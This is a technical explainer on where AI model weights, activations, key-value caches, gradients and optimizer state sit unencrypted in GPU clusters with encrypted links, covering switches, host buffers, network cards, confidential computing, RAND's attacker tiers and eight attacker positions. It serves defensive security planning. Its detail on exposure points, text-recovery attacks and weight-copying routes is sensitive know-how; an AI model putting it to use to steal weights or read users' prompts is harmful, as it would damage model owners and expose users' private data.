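# Where Model Data Stays Unencrypted in GPU Clusters with Encrypted Links

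## How model data moves through a GPU cluster and what link encryption covers

A GPU cluster is a set of servers, each with several graphics processing units (GPUs), joined by fast links so that they can train or run one AI model together. The largest models do not fit in a single server, so their data moves constantly between chips, between servers, and to and from storage. Operators can encrypt many of these links, which prevents anyone who taps a cable from reading the data. But the devices at either end decrypt the data to route it, store it or calculate with it. Each place where this happens is an exposure point, meaning that anyone who controls it or has read access to it can read the model data.

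### The data, and what a thief gets from it

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its owner, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Companies may not be ready for the thieves who most want to do this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

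Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes as an input passes through its layers. In a language model, researchers often call them hidden states. Some systems wrongly treat them as safe to share because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from an earlier result that two different inputs never produce the same sequence of last-layer hidden states, so the hidden states carry all the information in the text. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. That attack required the model's weights. Another of their attacks worked without them, using only similar prompts whose activations the attacker could observe, and scored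 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every earlier token it stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache often runs to gigabytes and lasts longer than ordinary activations, and servers send it to one another or save it to storage. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always process, send and store the cache unencrypted for speed. The researchers reconstructed users' prompts from it, assuming an attacker who had both the cache and the model's weights. Their simplest method reverses the calculation that produced the keys and values, but it fails on many current models because these compress keys and values into smaller vectors. A second method compares the stolen cache with caches computed for candidate tokens, and it works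 at any layer. The researchers also built a scrambling scheme that defeated these attacks, usually adding less than 1% delay.

Gradients appear only in training. They give the direction and size of the change that each weight needs, and they leak training text for a reason that is easy to write down. Take one layer that multiplies its inputs *Z* (one row per token, *d* numbers per row) by a weight matrix *W* to give *Q*. With *L* as the training loss, the gradient is

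∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the token vectors in *Z*. If the batch holds fewer than *d* tokens, the columns span a limited subspace that contains the true token vectors, and an attacker can search for text whose vectors lie in it. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) did this against models of up to 4 billion parameters. They still recovered meaningful text after adding noise meant to protect privacy, with word-overlap scores above 70% at moderate noise levels.

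Their setting was federated learning, in which separate organizations send gradients to a central server. A large training run is harder to attack because it sums gradients over far more than *d* tokens, so the subspace generally fills the whole space and this clue disappears. The gradient on one GPU before summing comes from fewer tokens, so it reveals more than the summed gradient. But summing does not guarantee that the text is protected. *SOMP* (2026) recovers text from aggregated gradients, and its largest gains over earlier attacks come with longer sequences and larger batches.

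Optimizer state is the training software's running record of past gradients. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two numbers per weight. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) reports that these take up twice as many bytes as the weights when all are stored in 32-bit format. A model with 100 billion parameters would have 400 GB of weights and 800 GB of optimizer state. Training systems frequently save both to storage in checkpoints so that a run can survive a failure. A thief who takes a whole checkpoint gets the model and can resume training it from that point.

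### The hardware, in the order data meets it

The host CPU is a server's ordinary processor. It runs the operating system and, in a cloud, the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several virtual machines. When a model starts up, the CPU typically reads the weights from storage into host memory. GPUs and network cards then fetch data from host memory themselves, using direct memory access (DMA) over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices.

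The GPU does the heavy arithmetic and keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the same package as the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studied a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs of 80 GB each, for a total of 640 GB. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 GB, so an operator has to spread it over at least four of these servers, and activations then cross the network with every token.

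Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own GPU-to-GPU connection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Hopper-generation system in which four NVLink switch chips connect eight GPUs. Newer designs extend such links across a whole rack.

Traffic for other racks leaves through a network card. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* compares current cards to a server on a chip, with their own processor cores and ports that run at 400 or 800 gigabits per second. The card is therefore another computer that an attacker can take over. Data can reach the card through host memory, or the card can read GPU memory directly using GPUDirect RDMA.

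Traffic goes from the cards into a network of switches that use Ethernet or InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet that became established in supercomputing. A switch holds each packet briefly in a buffer while it picks the outgoing port. In training, much of the traffic comes from all-reduce operations, which sum the gradients from many GPUs and give every GPU the total. Some switches can compute these sums themselves, as with NVIDIA's SHARP, but they must be able to read the gradients to do so. Storage on the far side of this network holds training data, checkpoints and sometimes key-value caches.

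### One message, two switches

Security engineers sort encryption by the state of the data. Encryption at rest covers data on a disk, encryption in transit covers data on a wire, and encryption in use covers data while a processor works on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that, until recently, practitioners used only the first two.

"Encrypted in transit" can describe two different arrangements. Suppose server A sends a block of activations to server B through switch 1 and then switch 2, so the data crosses three cables.

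With link encryption, also called hop-by-hop encryption, each cable has its own key. The usual standard on Ethernet is MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE). When machine A sends a message to machine B through two switches, A's network card encrypts the message with the first key. Switch 1 decrypts it, holds it in its buffer, and encrypts it again with the second key. Switch 2 does the same with the third key. With end-to-end encryption, A's card uses a key that only B's card shares, and encrypts everything except the header that the switches need for routing.

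| Where the message is | Link encryption | End-to-end encryption between cards |
|---|---|---|
| A's network card | Readable | Readable |
| Cable to switch 1 | Encrypted, key 1 | Encrypted, shared key |
| Switch 1 | Readable | Header only |
| Cable to switch 2 | Encrypted, key 2 | Encrypted, shared key |
| Switch 2 | Readable | Header only |
| Cable to B | Encrypted, key 3 | Encrypted, shared key |
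| B's network card | Readable | Readable |

The switch maker Extreme Networks lists deep packet inspection as a feature of MACsec's hop-by-hop operation in its manual, since equipment along the path can examine the contents of the traffic it forwards. On the cable, MACsec hides nearly everything except the source and destination hardware addresses, according to Nokia's documentation. A wiretapper can still learn which devices exchange traffic, and how much.

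MACsec works this way by design, for reasons given in Seaman's 2013 note *MACsec hops*. Switches have to change some fields in a frame, such as its priority, as they forward it. Because MACsec protects the whole frame, each switch has to decrypt it and encrypt it again. Putting the encryption in chips that already move the data saves memory bandwidth. Tying keys to links keeps the number of keys small, and the keys remain valid when the network reroutes traffic.

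Link protection also guards against an attack that end-to-end encryption of the contents would not prevent. Most switches learn where a device sits from the sender address on each frame, so an attacker who can inject frames on an unprotected link can divert or block someone else's traffic. According to the MACsec standard, which Seaman quotes, MACsec cannot protect against attacks that come through the trusted devices themselves, and it complements end-to-end security without replacing it. An operator who distrusts the switches therefore needs both MACsec and end-to-end encryption.

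End-to-end encryption is hard to scale. If every pair of network cards needs a separate key, a cluster with 10,000 cards needs about 50 million keys. IPsec, the established protocol for encrypting internet traffic between two endpoints, works poorly with very large numbers of connections. In June 2025, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published a specification with a new security layer meant for large clusters. According to Semiconductor Engineering, this layer runs only on the network cards, and switches forward its packets without taking part in the encryption.

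### Moving the endpoint moves the exposure

In all of these cases, data is readable wherever a device encrypts, decrypts or computes on it, so moving the endpoint of the encryption changes where the data is exposed.

On long links between data centers, manufacturers are starting to build MACsec into the optical transceiver, the plug-in module at the end of the fiber. This encrypts the signal in the fiber but not the electrical signal between the module and the rest of the switch. End-to-end encryption between network cards keeps data unreadable in the switches, but it is still readable in the cards and usually in whatever memory they read from. If software on the CPU encrypts the message before it reaches the card, the data is readable in host memory but not in the card. An operator can move the encryption endpoint into the GPU but no further, because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point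 out, the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. They judged that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, was not ready for AI models at the necessary scale and speed. Gu and colleagues, looking at the hardware, also conclude that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it runs.

To judge a product, it is much more useful to ask which chip holds the key and what sits between that chip and the next one than to ask whether the product is encrypted.

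### What confidential computing promises

The plaintext has to exist somewhere, so the remaining option is to restrict who can access it, which confidential computing does in hardware. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for weights that must be protected from theft by state-backed groups.

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host operating system and the hypervisor. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever runs the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. With a confidential VM, the processor encrypts data with that VM's own temporary key before sending it to the memory chips. This is meant to prevent both the cloud company's administrators and an intruder who has taken over the host from reading the data. The protection covers only the CPU and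 the VM's private memory. Data bound for a disk or a network card has to pass through memory that outsiders can read, so software in the VM must encrypt it first. The isolation has also had flaws. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers on flaws in the AMD and Intel designs, which require prompt firmware and microcode updates.

CC mode extends the protection of a confidential VM to an NVIDIA GPU, starting with the Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur state its goals: the host can neither read nor alter the code and data, and a probe on the PCIe or memory bus captures nothing usable. Inside the GPU, the data is still unencrypted, in a compute protected region that the host cannot read. Access control and the difficulty of opening the chip package protect it there. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. Traffic to other GPUs and servers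 is a separate issue that is easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device attached to its host and leave the links between accelerators out of scope.

Attestation lets a customer check that these promises apply to the machine in use. The hardware takes fingerprints of its firmware and configuration and signs them, using a signature whose trust depends on a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer compares the fingerprints with known good values before handing over anything valuable. A key server can automate this check by releasing the key to encrypted weights only to an environment whose signed fingerprints match. A match shows that the hardware is genuine, runs the expected firmware and has its protections switched on, but not that the firmware is free of bugs. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge the signed fingerprints,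 so Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the service provider must guarantee that the key stays secret.

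## Listing the places where data is unencrypted and who could reach them

An operator can find a cluster's exposure points by following the model data from device to device and recording five facts at each one: what data is there, how much of it, how long it stays, who holds the keys, and who can read it. The answers are hard to determine because they depend on how the training software splits up the model. For example, an engineer who changes a setting to save memory can put the weights on a link that previously carried only gradients.

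### Filling in the inventory

An inventory that covers only the main route, from storage to the GPUs and out through the switches, will miss some places where data is unencrypted. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a data center into computing, storage, access and management zones, and the last two are easy to forget. The access zone contains the gateway that receives users' requests. Operators often have to log prompts and answers there, so text that they encrypt on every cable may also sit in a log file. The management zone holds little model data, but its tools can control the machines that hold the rest. Stray copies also need their own rows in the inventory, because one of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists is finding an additional, less secure copy.

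The time column shows which exposures are brief and which are lasting. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a model in service stays unchanged in GPU memory through millions of requests, so an attacker can copy it piece by piece and assemble the pieces later. They consider training safer in this respect because the weights keep changing, but this gives less protection late in a run, when the weights change very little from one step to the next. Guo and Tomlinson warn that data can also remain after a job ends, so if nobody clears the GPU's memory properly, the next customer may be able to read it.

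It helps to list both the device that holds the key and the party that controls that device in the key column. With MACsec, that means listing the switch and its owner as well as the network card. In confidential-computing mode, up to eight GPUs on NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers can encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. The last column should list everyone who could read the data, whether or not company policy allows it.

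### Byte counts for a 70-billion-parameter model

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB, and a thief needs nothing else of comparable size to run the model. Training needs much more memory. The usual method does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because rounding to 16 bits would erase many small updates. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way to divide this data among GPUs, counts 16 bytes per parameter with the Adam optimizer. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) applies that count to a model of this size.

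| Data | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| All of it | 16 | 1,120 GB |

A checkpoint needs only the master weights and Adam's averages, or 840 GB, because the software can regenerate the rest.

Activations are much smaller than the weights. Mehta estimates a model's parameter count as 12 × *L* × *H*², where *L* is the number of layers and *H* is how many numbers represent each token. With 80 layers and *H* = 8,192, this gives about 64 billion parameters, close enough to the example. One token's activations between two layers then take 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 16 KB. Activations for the 4,112-token medical prompt that Dong and colleagues recovered would take 67 MB, about one two-thousandth of the size of the weights.

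This difference matters for any defense that relies on slowing a thief down. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, requires hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the systems holding the weights. Under a cap of 10 KB per second, 140 GB would take 162 days to leave, while the text of that medical prompt, at roughly 16 KB, would take two seconds. According to the draft, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

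### One all-reduce, step by step

In the simplest form of distributed training, each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different text. The GPUs must then add up their gradients, commonly with a ring all-reduce. Suppose there are eight GPUs, each in a different server. Every GPU cuts its 140 GB gradient into eight chunks of 17.5 GB and sends one chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After seven rounds, each GPU holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then travel around the ring for another seven rounds until every GPU has all of them. With *n* GPUs, each one sends

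2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × 140 GB = 2 × 7/8 × 140 GB = 245 GB

in every training step.

Gradients sent around an encrypted ring are still exposed to each GPU they pass through. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in confidential-computing mode. Each GPU decrypts the chunk it receives, adds to it, and encrypts the result for its neighbor. It also decrypts and re-encrypts the finished chunks, although it has nothing left to add to them.

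An eavesdropper on one unencrypted link of this ring records 245 GB per step. Half of this is seven of the eight finished chunks, and the rest is partial sums. The first of the partial sums is a chunk from a single GPU, which is the most useful one for recovering training text. A real cluster usually runs several rings over parallel cables, in which case a tap on one cable records only a share of the data.

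### What each kind of parallelism puts on the links

Data parallelism copies the whole model onto every GPU, which is wasteful and, at 1,120 GB per GPU, impossible for a model of this size. Sharded data parallelism divides the model data among the GPUs instead. In its full form, each of the eight GPUs stores an eighth of everything, or 140 GB. That is still too much for an 80 GB H100, but some newer GPUs can hold it. Before computing a layer, the GPUs send one another their pieces of its weights, and afterward they discard the pieces they received. They do this once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Mehta puts the total at about 368 GB sent per GPU per step, two thirds of it weights.

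An eavesdropper can capture much more here than with plain data parallelism. One link of the ring carries seven eighths of every layer's weights in each step, and a tap on a second link can supply the missing eighth. Dividing the weights also gives little protection against someone who controls a GPU, because watching its memory for one full step reveals the entire model. A single snapshot of that memory contains only an eighth of the weights plus the layer the GPU has just assembled, which is about 1.6 GB.

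Partial sharding splits only the optimizer state, or the optimizer state and gradients. Mehta's accounting leaves out a transfer in these forms that matters for security. If each GPU updates only its own eighth of the weights but keeps a full copy, it has to get the other seven eighths from the other GPUs after every update. These forms therefore also send weights across the network at every step. Even plain data parallelism commonly sends them once, when the software copies the starting weights to all the GPUs.

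Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU holds part of the layer, computes a partial result, and exchanges activations with the others to complete it. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers and passes activations from one block to the next. In training, gradients with respect to those activations travel in the opposite direction. With either method, the weights stay on their assigned GPUs during normal operation, so a thief who controls one GPU out of eight gets about an eighth of the model. Large runs combine these methods, and operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack because it exchanges data several times per layer. They use the network between racks for other kinds of parallelism.

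Reinforcement learning adds another data flow, between inference workers and a training group. The workers generate answers with a recent copy of the model and send the text to the training group, which learns from the graded answers. The workers then need the updated weights, and each update sends up to 140 GB to each copy of the model.

| Method | What crosses the links | Amount in the example | What a full recording gives an eavesdropper |
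|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallel | Gradients, plus weights at the start | 245 GB per GPU per step | Changes to the weights, sometimes training text |
| Fully sharded data parallel | Gradients and weights | 368 GB per GPU per step | The weights |
| Tensor parallel | Activations within each layer | 16 KB per token for each complete result | Prompts and answers |
| Pipeline parallel | Activations between blocks, and their gradients in training | 16 KB per token in each direction | Prompts and answers |
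| Reinforcement learning | New weights to inference workers, text back | Up to 140 GB per copy per update | The weights in a form ready to run, and the generated text |

Gradients alone do not reveal the weights, because they describe changes from an unknown starting point. But if a company fine-tunes a public model, the starting point is known, and an eavesdropper who records every summed gradient and knows the optimizer settings could apply the same updates and get nearly the same model. The copy would be worse if the eavesdropper missed some steps or chunks.

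The best text recovery from activations required the model's weights, so an attacker who has stolen the weights, or who knows that the service runs a public model, can read much more from a tap on a pipeline link. Activations don't contain the weights. With enough recordings, an attacker could in principle train a new model to imitate a block of layers, but that would take far more work than copying the 140 GB of weights and would produce only an approximation.

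For the eight-server example, with full sharding and MACsec on every link, part of the inventory looks like this:

| Device | Data and amount | How long | Who holds the keys | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage server | Checkpoints, 840 GB each | Until someone deletes them | The storage service, unless the training job encrypts first | Storage administrators, if the service has the key |
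| Host memory | Part of a checkpoint on its way out, 105 GB per server | Seconds to minutes | Nobody, unless the job runs in a confidential VM | Host administrators |
| GPU memory | 140 GB per GPU, plus activations and borrowed layers | The whole run | Nobody, as the contents are unencrypted | Host administrators, unless CC mode blocks them |
| Network card | Weights and gradients, 368 GB sent per step | Briefly | The card | Whoever controls its firmware |
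| Switch | The same traffic, from every server connected to it | Briefly | The switch | Switch administrators |

The table would change if the operator moved data out of GPU memory to save space, which Mehta calls offloading. The weights, master copy and optimizer state would then stay in host memory or on local disks, where host administrators could read 980 GB of data throughout the run.

### Eight attacker positions

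A cable tap exposes only the signal on a wire or fiber, and link encryption stops an attacker from reading the contents. The risk is highest between sites, where the traffic may cross public infrastructure (Guo and Tomlinson).

A switch administrator or an outsider who has compromised the switch's software can read whatever the switch decrypts. Either may be able to copy traffic to another port without disturbing the training run.

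A host administrator controls a server's operating system or hypervisor. Without confidential computing, the administrator can read host memory and usually GPU memory too, which makes the role one of the most powerful in the cluster.

The management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets staff restart and repair the machine remotely. It has its own network connection and runs independently of the main operating system. Guo and Tomlinson report that it can change startup settings and install firmware, and that researchers have found flaws that allow full remote access and provide a route from the controller into the server. An attacker who controls it may not see model data at first but can prepare the machine to leak it later.

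A co-tenant, meaning another customer on the same hardware, might break out of a virtual machine, find leftover data in GPU memory, or exploit a badly separated network. Jain and colleagues also consider another customer's GPU on the same NVLink fabric. They describe its ability to see its neighbors' memory as a potential risk, which is weaker evidence than a working attack. They also cite an earlier attack, TunnelS, in which a host outside the serving job used modified drivers to copy GPU memory while the PCIe connection was idle, without interrupting the model's work.

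A technician can open a server and attach bus probes to the connections between chips. Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who can do this and also controls all the host software. They trust only what is inside the CPU and GPU packages. According to Jain and colleagues, inference software stores weights in long continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker with raw data from a probe can work out where each layer begins and what shape it has. They cite an attack called Hermes, which rebuilt neural networks without loss from PCIe traffic alone.

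A laboratory that can open chip packages can reach the GPU's memory and processor, which hold unencrypted data. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory, not just the small part of the chip that stores keys.

A supply-chain attacker alters hardware, firmware or software before the operator installs it. For example, a tampered switch lets the attacker see what a switch administrator can see, and a tampered GPU could bypass every protection in CC mode. Software is much easier to attack this way than chips. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package among the dependencies of PyTorch, a popular training library.

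### RAND's tiers and what has followed them

A position that exposes unencrypted data matters less if an attacker cannot reach it. RAND therefore sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. The figures for each tier are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
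| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers choosing easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | State-backed groups, intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

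Each attacker tier has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. Insiders are in OC3 because they start with access, even though one employee has far less money and help than a criminal group. That tier includes dishonest employees who work as switch administrators, host administrators or technicians with bus probes. An outsider can reach the same positions by stealing credentials or exploiting a flaw. A co-tenant may need only an account and a payment card to get into position, although doing damage from there takes skill. Tapping long-distance cables becomes more plausible at OC4, where RAND assumes attackers have access to intercepted communications. Opening advanced chips or altering them at the factory best fits attackers in OC4 and OC5.

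RAND's requirements show that link encryption covers little on its own. RAND requires encryption in transit at SL2, but explicitly excludes insiders from that level's threat model. SL3 addresses insiders mainly by reducing the number of people with access to the weights and requiring them to use software that resists copying. The exposure points remain, but fewer people can reach them. Confidential computing, which aims to shut out even a host administrator, is not required until SL4. If the reviews reported by EconoTimes are right that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, protection against dishonest insiders is about the most they have achieved.

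These placements are expert judgments, and they are least reliable for the attacks and attackers that matter most to this inventory. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on wiretaps, physical access and supply-chain attacks. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. The staffing figures date from 2024, and Guo and Tomlinson note that AI now lowers the barrier for attackers, so a small group can probably do more than its size in the table suggests.

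Later work keeps the tiers and focuses on the top level. IFP, a US think tank, proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five tiers unchanged and applies them to research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It keeps the 2024 levels for weights.

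In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues translate SL5 into specific requirements for hardware and buildings, including encryption between GPUs and end-to-end encryption that excludes the host. Each group of systems holding weights must stay inside a single facility. Transfers above the bandwidth cap must use encrypted physical media, which they acknowledge may make training across several sites infeasible. Sites could still have encrypted links between them, each with at least two encryptors from different suppliers, but these links could not directly connect two groups of weight-holding systems.

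In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can build SL5 facilities with proven technology, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. That conclusion applies to purpose-built sites that run finished models with fixed software and limited connections. A large training cluster, where weights and gradients cross the network at every step, is much harder to secure.

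## Checking host memory and network cards

The inventory for the eight-server example had one row for host memory, for a checkpoint on its way to storage. A real server can hold model data in at least seven kinds of host buffer. Encrypting the cables protects none of these buffers, and some of them keep the data for hours after a job ends. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) notes that prompts, generated text, key-value caches and weights are all plaintext in an ordinary server's memory.

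### Seven kinds of host buffer

A GPU fetches data by physical address, so the operating system must not move the data during the transfer. Software therefore first copies weights or training text into a buffer in pinned memory, which is locked in place. Pinning memory is slow, so PyTorch and similar frameworks keep old buffers for the next transfer instead of releasing them. The previous contents stay readable until new data overwrites them.

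Communication libraries have their own staging buffers. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduce and similar operations, sends data through buffers in host memory when two GPUs, or a GPU and a network card, cannot reach each other directly. These buffers are only 4 MB each by default, but all the traffic on that route passes through them. In the fully sharded example, that traffic amounts to 368 GB per GPU per training step, so an intruder who keeps copying the buffers can collect most of the weights.

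Writing a checkpoint to storage can take minutes, so checkpoint staging first copies the training state into host memory, then writes that copy to storage while the GPUs continue training. Some systems keep the latest copy in memory so that a crashed job can restart quickly. In the example, this would leave 105 GB of master weights and optimizer state in every server's memory for the whole run.

Serving software often moves the key-value caches of idle conversations from the GPU to host memory and brings them back when the user returns. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each storing 1,024 two-byte numbers per key and per value, a common compressed size. One token then takes 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or 328 KB, and the 4,112-token medical prompt takes 1.35 GB. A server with a terabyte of free host memory could hold about 740 conversations of that length.

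The file cache is an easy buffer to overlook. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory, so after a server loads 140 GB of weights into its GPUs, a second copy can stay in host memory until another program needs the space. On a server with plenty of memory, that may never happen. Disk encryption doesn't protect this copy, because the operating system decrypts the data before caching it. The cached copy stays encrypted only if the program that loads the weights decrypts them itself.

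Swap and crash dumps write the contents of memory to disk, where they survive a reboot. When memory runs short, the operating system moves rarely used data to swap. It can move any ordinary buffer, but not pinned memory. A crash dump is a snapshot of the memory of a program, the operating system or a GPU, which engineers use to diagnose failures. Model data can leave the cluster after a single crash if they copy the dump to a laptop or send it to a supplier.

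| Buffer | How to find it | How to shorten or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned transfer buffers | The framework's record of pinned memory | Reuse a small fixed set, overwrite it after loading, and end the loading process |
| Communication staging | NCCL's startup log, which names the route for each connection | Use direct GPU links within a server and GPUDirect RDMA between servers |
| Checkpoint staging | Host memory use before, during and after a save | Save in smaller pieces, encrypt each piece before writing it, then clear the buffer |
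| Key-value cache | The serving software's offloading settings | Turn offloading off, or limit its size and age |
| File cache | Linux tools that list which files are in memory | Bypass the cache when reading weights, or tell Linux to drop them after loading |
| Swap | The operating system's list of swap devices | Turn it off, or encrypt it with a new random key at every boot |
| Crash dumps | Dump settings for programs, the operating system and GPUs, plus a search for old files | Turn them off in production, or exclude model data and encrypt the rest |

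When a program frees a buffer, the old data stays in the memory chips until Linux clears that memory to give it to another program. A startup setting makes Linux clear memory as soon as a program frees it, though this slows the system somewhat. To check the whole list at once, an operator can load a dummy model filled with a recognizable pattern, end the job, and search the server's memory and disks for the pattern.

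GPUDirect Storage can remove checkpoint staging because it moves data between GPU memory and storage without a buffer in the CPU's memory, according to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*. But software on the CPU then cannot encrypt the checkpoint, so the job has to encrypt it on the GPU or leave encryption to the storage system, whose administrators may hold the key.

In a confidential VM, most of these buffers are in private memory that the host cannot read. The exceptions are swap, crash dumps and checkpoints, which software in the VM has to encrypt before they go to disk. Keeping data on the GPU is also faster. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a small model that had to restore key-value caches from host memory, and found that CC mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid advise against moving caches or weights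 off the GPU in CC mode.

### A packet's route through the network card

Suppose a GPU has to send the 67 MB of activations for the medical prompt to a GPU in another server, and the network cards encrypt everything they send.

Without GPUDirect RDMA, the first GPU copies the data over PCIe into a pinned buffer in host memory. The network card reads it from there, again over PCIe, then splits it into packets, encrypts them and sends them. The card in the other server decrypts the packets and writes the contents into a host buffer, and the second GPU copies them from there. The data is encrypted only between the two cards. It crosses PCIe four times as plaintext and sits unencrypted in the host memory and network card of both servers.

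With GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads the GPU's memory directly, and the card at the other end writes directly to the second GPU's memory. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes this as direct read and write access between devices, with no copy in host memory. The data crosses PCIe in plaintext twice instead of four times. It is still readable on the PCIe connection, in any PCIe switch between the GPU and the card, and inside the card. NVIDIA (2025) describes the same kind of PCIe path between a Blackwell GPU and a ConnectX-8 network card on its Grace Blackwell platform.

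This matters to an operator who distrusts technicians or the card's supplier. A probe on the PCIe connection can capture the data before the card encrypts it, and the Hermes attack used only PCIe traffic. Someone who controls the card's firmware can read every message and, with GPUDirect RDMA, may be able to read more of the GPU's memory than the card should send. The IOMMU, a unit in the CPU, can limit which memory each device reaches. However, many clusters without virtual machines let the PCIe switch pass data directly between the card and GPU for speed, and this traffic bypasses the IOMMU.

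The operator can keep unencrypted data off the card by encrypting it on the CPU first, but this takes many CPU cores at network speeds. Asad and Grunseid found that one core could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second. A 400-gigabit card sends 50 GB per second, so it would need about 3.6 cores for outgoing data and the same for incoming data. Eight cards would need about 58 cores. The data would also have to go through host memory, which removes the benefit of GPUDirect RDMA.

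### Traffic between servers in CC mode

An operator who turns on CC mode loses GPUDirect RDMA. In the August 2025 release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) lists the feature as incompatible with CC mode and with Protected PCIe, a related mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential VM. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that it was still blocked on B200 GPUs with a newer driver. The restriction follows from the security design because, according to NVIDIA's operations guide, software cannot pass references to protected GPU memory outside the trusted boundary, and an ordinary network card is outside that boundary.

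The first GPU therefore encrypts the 67 MB of activations and places them in a staging buffer, and the CPU decrypts them into the confidential VM's private memory. The network card cannot read private memory, so software in the VM has to copy the data into another shared buffer, which both the card and the host can read.

NCCL doesn't encrypt its network traffic. Unless the operator adds encryption, the activations sit as plaintext in memory that the host administrator can read, even when both the VM and the GPU are in confidential mode and have passed attestation. MACsec in the network card doesn't prevent this, because the card encrypts the data only after reading it from that memory. The VM needs its own encrypted tunnel to the VM on the other server, with keys that never leave the two VMs. Anyone reviewing a multi-server confidential cluster should check for this tunnel first.

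The detour is also slow. In a single-process test, Yin and Wang measured 57 GB per second from a B300 GPU to its host with CC mode off and 12 GB per second with it on. At the lower rate, the 368 GB that each GPU sends per step in the fully sharded example would take about 31 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for a 400-gigabit card at full speed. Running many processes in parallel raised the rate to 40 GB per second, but the tunnel then also has to encrypt all of that data.

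Some serving systems use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, and send key-value caches between them. When the groups are in different servers, these systems usually use RDMA for speed. Asad and Grunseid expect this design to be harder to run in CC mode but did not measure the effect. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep each copy of the model within one server. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, roughly ten times the 140 GB in the example, but the largest training runs can't be kept within one server.

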